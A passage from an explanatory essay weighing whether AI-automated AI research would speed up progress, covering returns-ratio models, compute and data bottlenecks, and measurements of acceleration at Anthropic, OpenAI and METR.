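| Exponent, 1+λ−β | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Change in doubling time with each doubling | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
| Doubling time after ten doublings | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total time for the first ten doublings | 45 months | 84 months |

When λ is 0.6, each doubling of A raises the workforce's output by 52%, but the growing difficulty divides the resulting percentage growth by 1.41. Growth therefore speeds up by 7%. When λ is 0.4, the extra labour raises output by only 32%, which is too little to offset the difficulty, so growth slows.

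Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. They would take 60 months at a constant pace, so the difference between acceleration and deceleration is fairly modest at first, but it grows later. In the accelerating case, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after seven and a half years, although a minimum generation time would prevent that. In the decelerating case, efficiency also grows without limit, eventually at roughly the tenth power of time.

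The proportionality thesis could therefore be true even if r were below 1, because design capacity is defined without a time limit. When λ is 0.4, every system can still produce one twice as efficient as itself, but each doubling takes longer, so the gaps between systems released on a fixed schedule would shrink. Suppose a laboratory released a new system every six months, with proportional gaps of about 100% at the start. After ten doublings, the gap would be 41% if λ were 0.4 and 300% if λ were 0.6, assuming growth continued at the rate reached by then.

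### How large is the returns ratio?

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson introduce r with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same computer can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and if each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Because the workforce doubles each time, doublings speed up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, and slow down if it grows by more.

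Estimating r for real research means comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from Epoch, a research group that measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
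| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as SAT problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch's central estimate of r is 1.4, but its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both acceleration and deceleration. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch, in which r was at least as high.

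The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It is the median rate of improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, divided by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. But close to half of the families hardly improved at all, so the median falls just above that group, and a slightly different selection of families could have produced an r near zero. Most of those programmers also did not work on improving algorithms. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this result.

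They then adjust r upward for two reasons. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as better scaffolds and techniques that let a model produce text faster, which might as much as double r. Software progress also gives AI new abilities, not just cheaper versions of old ones, which might plausibly double r again. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 for current AI research.

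All this progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of it may have depended on that growth. If the stock of chips is fixed, the estimate of r is halved to about 0.5 to 2. The same adjustment reduces the measured value for computer vision from 1.4 to 0.7. Much of the case for acceleration with fixed hardware therefore depends on the upward adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements.

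Eth and Davidson acknowledge other problems with the estimates. The average researcher's ability may have risen or fallen as the field grew. The vision data cover the computation needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a computer can run depends on the computation needed to operate each one. Also, r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows. They think that limit is probably far away, partly because they expect the first AI able to automate research to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up.

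Two papers from 2026 give reasons for more caution. Ord argues that measuring r over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. He would count a value above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, but would also want to know whether r had been rising or falling. Small differences in r near the threshold have large effects, and the available measurements are rough. Burtsev concludes that existing data show rapid progress in algorithms but don't separate how strongly AI speeds up research from how much harder research is becoming. He therefore offers scenarios rather than an updated estimate.

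In Jones's model, r determines whether progress accelerates but not by how much. In the first case above, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 11% less time. Davidson's median assumption in his note on retraining is that five doublings of efficiency double the pace of progress, which requires λ to exceed β by 0.2.

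Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. That may be as much as AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3 instead, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

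### More researchers, or better ones?

Doubling A in this model doubles the number of AI researchers but makes none of them more able. AI_2 is as good a designer as AI_1 and costs half as much. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. The proportionality thesis is about more intelligent designers, so even a precise measurement showing r above 1 would not confirm it.

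Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since an AI workforce could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was the better use of its resources. Turing's work illustrates why it might be, since most likely none of a thousand average people would have done it.

Eth and Davidson include such gains by counting an improvement in ability as one doubling if it increases AI's intellectual output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This requires knowing how many weaker researchers match one better researcher. If one copy of AI_2 matches three copies of AI_1 at routine programming, the number for that work is three. But there is no such number when AI_2 has an idea that AI_1 would never have had, however many copies were running.

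Speed is easier to include. When λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 52%, because they get in one another's way. Making every researcher twice as fast doubles output, since the same team does two weeks' work in one, provided it doesn't have to wait for experiments. If all efficiency gains went into speed, λ would in effect be 1. With β at 0.5, each doubling would then take 29% less time than the last, instead of 7% less.

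If designers were fast and numerous enough, the distinction between more labour and more intelligence might matter less. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be many levels beyond us, even if the algorithms behind it were not much better than ours.

However, greater efficiency does not automatically bring every ability. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current architectures and training methods succeed at tasks where there is no clear way to rate the output. If he is right, efficiency could become infinite in the model while real AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking. If choosing research directions were one of them, running more copies of these systems would not remove the bottleneck.

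### The reproduction number of an improvement

Burtsev's model of "criticality" asks what one small improvement does to the next. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for the average number of people each patient infects, and Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder, and χ (chi) is the fraction of the potential benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. An improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1.

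Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 3% more productive, but the laboratory loses half of that benefit and the remaining problems are 2% harder. The actual gain in productivity is 1.5%, so R is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the laboratory loses only a fifth of the benefit, the gain is 2.4% and R is 1.2.

Burtsev's logarithmic measure of capability corresponds to the logarithm of A in Jones's equation, with his a corresponding to λ and his σ to β. If there are no losses, his number R therefore equals λ/β, which is the returns ratio r.

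The model then adds several factors that r leaves out, including the loss of potential benefit. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, more than five sixths of that benefit must survive for R to exceed 1. A laboratory can lose some of it when AI's proposals fail evaluation, when nobody can run them safely, or when they wait for human review. Greater autonomy doesn't always help, because a fully automated laboratory may produce results that never reach the next model, while one with many people may use AI's work efficiently.

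Growth also depends on the delay before one improvement helps to produce the next. However much research a laboratory does, an extra gain can grow by a factor of at most R in each cycle. If a cycle takes six months, the gain can double every six months when R is 2, but doubling takes at least 12 cycles, or six years, when R is 1.06. A system just past the threshold can therefore take a long time to show noticeable growth, as Fermi's reactor did.

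Burtsev also lets R change as AI improves. In his scenarios, χ rises as AI can do more of the research, and σ rises as the field approaches the limits of its current methods. R therefore rises at first and falls later. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is broadly competent across important tasks, halfway to those limits, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four fifths of the way.

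| Scenario | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak supercriticality | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient take-off | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev set the scenario without feedback to reach AGI in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and chose the strength of the feedback to produce different patterns. The differences between scenarios are therefore more informative than the dates, which are not forecasts. Feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years even when R never rises above 0.2, and by 71 years when R exceeds 1 only slightly and falls below it again well before AGI. Crossing the threshold makes less difference than its name suggests, because feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still speeds up everything that follows.

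Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and an improvement at one also contributes 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but if both improve together, each gets back 1.1 times as much (0.7 + 0.4) in the next cycle, which is above the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations that share their advances freely move from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive laboratories, even though the open group puts in a fifth less effort. An estimate of r from a single company's records could therefore be below 1 while the industry was accelerating.

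## How far can computing power and experiments hold a smart designer back?

Jones's equation has one input, research labour. A laboratory also needs computing power for experiments, and extra AI researchers can't run experiments on chips that are already in use. If experiments are the scarcer input, a much better designer may progress only slightly faster.

To test a new architecture or a new mix of data, researchers have to train one model with the change and another without it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models. Experiments also take time, and some have to wait for the results of others. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points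 out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. The usual formula, with equal weights on labour and computing power, is

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

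where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Labour, computing power and output all start at 1. The table shows what happens to output when only labour increases.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a researcher who spends half of each week thinking and the other half waiting for experiments. If the researcher thinks ten times as fast, a week's work takes 55% of a week, so output rises to about 1.8 times its original level. Instant thinking would double output, because the experiments would still take half a week.

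A ceiling like this limits the initial speed-up, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. If research output has already reached its ceiling and β is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, each doubling of software efficiency takes 41% longer than the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take 37 years, compared with 45 months in the earlier case where labour was the only input and λ was 0.6.

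Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1 and computing power is fixed, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of people could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

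At an elasticity of exactly 1, more labour always helps, but not by much if computing takes up most of the budget. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so doubling labour alone would raise output by only 26%. Because labour's share is only about one third, the returns ratio must also be divided by three. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central estimates of the ratio for three fields of AI as 1.2 to 1.9, all of which would then fall below the threshold of 1.

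### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee. In their main estimate, computing per employee rose 2.58% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, an elasticity high enough to mean that labour and computing replace each other easily.

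They then assumed instead that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The estimates conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages but the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much relative to wages. A company that then buys far more computing per employee is responding to a lower price if computing is what it needs, but if it needs large experiments, it has kept buying something that became more expensive when it could have tried to replace it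 with staff.

Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing another way. They call this qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, although a high one of about 325 times at equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

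### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The size of experiments matters most if a good idea looks unimpressive in a small one. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than two, and all of them together by a factor of less than ten.

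They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues up to the largest budgets of 2023, the switch to early transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed another factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

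If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from a few ideas whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. A designer with a fixed stock of chips could not have made most of that progress. The measured pace also depends on the comparison. A series of ever larger modern transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with plain transformers of the same scale, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

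The results of the LSTM experiments are extrapolated a long way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of a large training run in 2023, and that a trend measured in small models may not hold in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and covered innovations only up to 2023, so their work leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress.

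In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. When the two were measured together, the improvement was about 1.57 times a year, roughly half the rate usually quoted, which fits the view that small models miss some of the gains. Patel and Han think better recipes mattered mainly because they prevented failures that would have ruined much larger training runs. They also found that improvements in data can be large without any growth in computing power, though they suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models.

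Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also increases.

Limited computing power may hold a smart designer back less than past progress suggests. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for methods that make better use of small runs. We can't tell from past progress how many such methods exist, because few people with large budgets had a reason to look for them.

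### Can a better designer get round the limit?

Designers can get around a shortage of chips by making experiments use less computing power. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs rise tenfold, so output does too, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. But this works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. A better algorithm makes the largest model more capable, but it does not let the chips handle more training runs of that size.

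Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the idea that only the largest experiments count. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet software progress apparently didn't slow down. This is good evidence that smaller experiments count too. It is weaker evidence that the largest ones hardly matter, because the number of researchers was also growing, and larger training runs may have been making old ideas more valuable.

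A more intelligent designer could also choose better experiments and stop bad ones early. Economists' estimates of the elasticity come from industries where firms hired more workers, not much better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. If that is even roughly right, the elasticity must be higher than 0.5 at equal weights, because at 0.5 no amount of labour could more than double output. However, the survey collected only eight guesses, and they were about human researchers, not AI.

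Evidence on AI designers is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But when the evaluation group METR had an agent speed up the training of a small language model, the agent found cheap improvements at first, then almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly. This was a single run, though it fits the pattern of agents quickly using up the easy improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models more capable AI separately from cheaper AI, but it leaves out the shortage of experiments, so it doesn't estimate the extent to which better judgement can make up for that shortage.

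The designer might also learn from small experiments what others learn from large ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, each generation would have to be better than the last at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which would be a recursive gain.

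Small training runs have a poor but not hopeless record of predicting what works at larger scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used fairly small runs to work out how to divide a growing computing budget between model size and data. They recommended too little data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the runs. But Gundlach and colleagues detected that the transformer's advantage grows with model size using models of fewer than 30 million parameters, by comparing how performance improved across several sizes. Unlike a designer testing hundreds of unfamiliar ideas, though, they already knew which design had won.

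Forethought concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates for other industries, and that the shortage of chips would have little effect early in an explosion. But the formula gives very different results within that range. With a thousand times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives 10 times the output, while an elasticity of 1 gives 32 times. Forethought is itself uncertain, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training computing (the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year.

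### Better chips, and more of them

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Because doubling both inputs doubles output, any ceiling on research rises with the stock of chips. AI can also raise the ceiling by helping to design or build chips.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and scaffolds. In the chip technology loop, it takes over the research of chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build the factories, machines and chips.

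| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | about 50% | about 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making a stock of new chips: many months | about 65% | about 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

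Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and its probabilities leave out regulation and conflict. The case for acceleration is simplest for chip production. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both, and any improvement in the robots speeds up growth. For chip technology, Forethought bases its case on how rapidly computing per dollar has grown, but some of the research behind that growth needed physical experiments as well as thinking.

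The loops with the longest delays also seem to be the hardest to automate. Software companies can observe their own researchers and collect data on every step of their work. Knowledge of chipmaking often passes from experienced specialists to apprentices, most of whom don't work at AI companies. Chip production also needs robots that can do many kinds of physical work. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to start first and the other two to add to it later.

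A software explosion could raise efficiency a thousandfold within months and then slow down, with years of building needed before progress sped up again. If software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate, progress might start at about its 2020–2024 pace and become extremely fast only after AI had expanded the industry around it. Or rapid software progress might shorten the delays in making chips. In each case, a weak software loop could delay an explosion without preventing it.

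AI companies can get more chips without robots, because better AI brings in money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop too, and note that it can add enough feedback to cause acceleration when software alone falls just short. But companies with the money for chips can't always find a place to put them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

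### Data that a data centre can't make

AI designers also need data, and some of it exists only outside the laboratory. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this need would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the best people, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thought and more computing.

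Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written so much about it. If an AI invents a replacement, nobody else will have written about it, and a few papers by the inventor won't be enough to teach its successor. The AI would first have to write many varied examples. An AI that matched human researchers on familiar methods might therefore fall behind them on its own inventions.

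Forethought's main claim is that these constraints multiply the time each stage takes by about the same factor. If every step takes 50% longer but each was going to be shorter than the last, each still is. The arithmetic is right, but only if the factor stays the same. In the earlier case where λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5, each doubling took only 7% less time than the one before. If the factor grew by 8% with each doubling, progress would slow down instead of speeding up. The further AI gets from anything people have written or done, the less obvious it is that the factor stays constant.

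For work outside AI research, Forethought suggests that a thousand people in each job could record what they do, giving more than 300 years of experience in four months. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need no more than that. This is plausible for work with quick results, but four months of recordings can't show the outcome of a decision that takes two years to have its effect. Companies may also refuse to share the data, since it could help their competitors.

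AI might become much better at AI research while improving slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because programming and mathematics are easier to check than most work. Even within AI research, the acceleration might be confined to the parts that are easy to check, and some of those have limited room for improvement. If a low-level program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, even a perfect designer can only make it twice as fast.

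### Smaller gaps or later ones?

A shortage of computing power for experiments mainly delays the intelligence gap between generations. A laboratory that needs 1,000 experiments for its next model and can run 100 a month will need ten months, but it can still build the model. If it releases a model every six months regardless, each will improve on the last by a smaller proportion than it could have.

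A shortage of computing power for training can limit how much smarter each generation is than the last. If the best available ideas help only in larger training runs, a designer can't make the next model better on the same chips by thinking longer. The limit lasts until the laboratory gets more chips, which usually takes months or years, or finds methods that work well without them. Nobody knows how long finding those methods would take a designer much better than any we have now.

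## Are the gaps between real AI generations growing?

AI has helped build several recent generations of leading models, so we can look for growing gaps among real systems. Most of the published figures concern Anthropic's Claude models, and many come from Anthropic. Tests of general capability are the most common, but a model can do better on them without being better at building its successor. A few tests measure particular research skills, and some studies estimate how much faster a company makes progress with AI's help.

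### Longer tasks

The evaluation group METR measures AI capability by "time horizon". It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. Anthropic reports that horizons used to double every seven months and now double roughly every four, so they now grow about eightfold a year instead of threefold.

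Anthropic illustrates this acceleration with three of its own models, released about a year apart.

| Model | Time horizon | Absolute gap | Proportional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 (March 2024) | 4 minutes | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 1.5 hours | 86 minutes | about 22-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 10.5 hours | 8-fold |

The absolute gap grew enormously, but the proportional gap shrank. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and the doubling times come from trend lines fitted to many more models. Still, these three are an odd choice to show that horizons are doubling faster, because the doubling time between them rose from under three months to four.

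METR's tasks are now too short to follow the trend much further. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what those tasks can measure. Beyond that limit, METR can't use them to tell a large improvement from a small one.

A time horizon can also grow without limit while intelligence does not. Suppose a model makes one fatal mistake, on average, in every ten hours of work, and the mistakes come at random. It completes a seven-hour task about half the time, so its time horizon is about seven hours. Halving its rate of mistakes would double its horizon, and eliminating them would make its horizon infinite. The model would then be perfectly reliable, as in Ord's example of tasks per mistake, but a year of its work might still be just a long series of one-hour steps that it could already do.

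Real mistakes aren't so evenly spread. If they were, a model's horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success, slightly above the figure Anthropic gives, and only about one hour for 80%. The model must therefore fail at some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length.

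OpenAI's internal records show similar unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference (running finished models). A single number for the length of task a model can handle hides these differences, and a laboratory that wants to automate its research needs agents that can do both kinds of work.

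Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating METR's trend gives the best model on 1 September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam uses the models those companies actually had, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large.

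Some of the difference probably comes from the work itself. Real requests are often vague, and some are impossible, so even an excellent human researcher might have a short horizon at 80% success. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Impossible tasks can't explain the slow growth unless they became more common, but harder tasks might. OpenAI says its researchers give agents increasingly complex work, so the agents could improve a lot without succeeding more often.

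### Better at parts of AI research

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

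Every model starts from the same code, so the test compares them fairly as designers, and by this measure Claude got much better in a year. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up by anywhere near 52 times. The test also doesn't capture how improvement gets harder over generations, since a real successor starts from code that its predecessors have already made fast.

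Writing faster code for a fixed goal is also the kind of work AI already does best. To test research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models each session up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases in November 2025, and later preferred Mythos Preview's in 64%, the figure Cunningham and colleagues cite.

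Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude usually has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split equally between the two kinds, a model with these scores would win about 42% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, although with 129 moments each percentage could be off by about eight points in either direction. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing a project, which might take months to prove worthwhile.

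On OpenAI's index of self-improvement ability, which covers a wider range of research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. This is only one gap, so we would need scores from at least one more generation to tell whether gaps on the index are growing. The index also doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

### More code, but how much more research?

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant for four years, then began to rise in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

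Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the figure implies a large increase in productivity. Kwa (2026) applies several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone make researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Agents may write longer programs for the same job, and they certainly write programs nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

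Such programs make productivity hard to define. Suppose an agent builds a dashboard that would have taken a researcher two days, but the researcher thinks it was worth only half an hour of work. AI has saved two days if we count the time the dashboard would have taken, but only half an hour if we count its value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value AI let them create, as distinct from how much faster it let them work, because the two answers can differ when AI changes which tasks people do.

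In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids part of the dashboard problem. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because some people may have answered without much thought and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

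METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence.

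Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one meaning of a fourfold productivity gain across everything researchers do. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having employees who, without any AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. In its assessment, Claude was very unlikely to have been that useful. One reason for doubt is that faster coding can leave a company waiting on other work. At Anthropic, people now can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

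According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance makes the company's research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further gains.

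The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. It says Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

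### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of the question so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models.

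METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to judge success. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement behind the estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR finds that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. The lower figure might mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic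 may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

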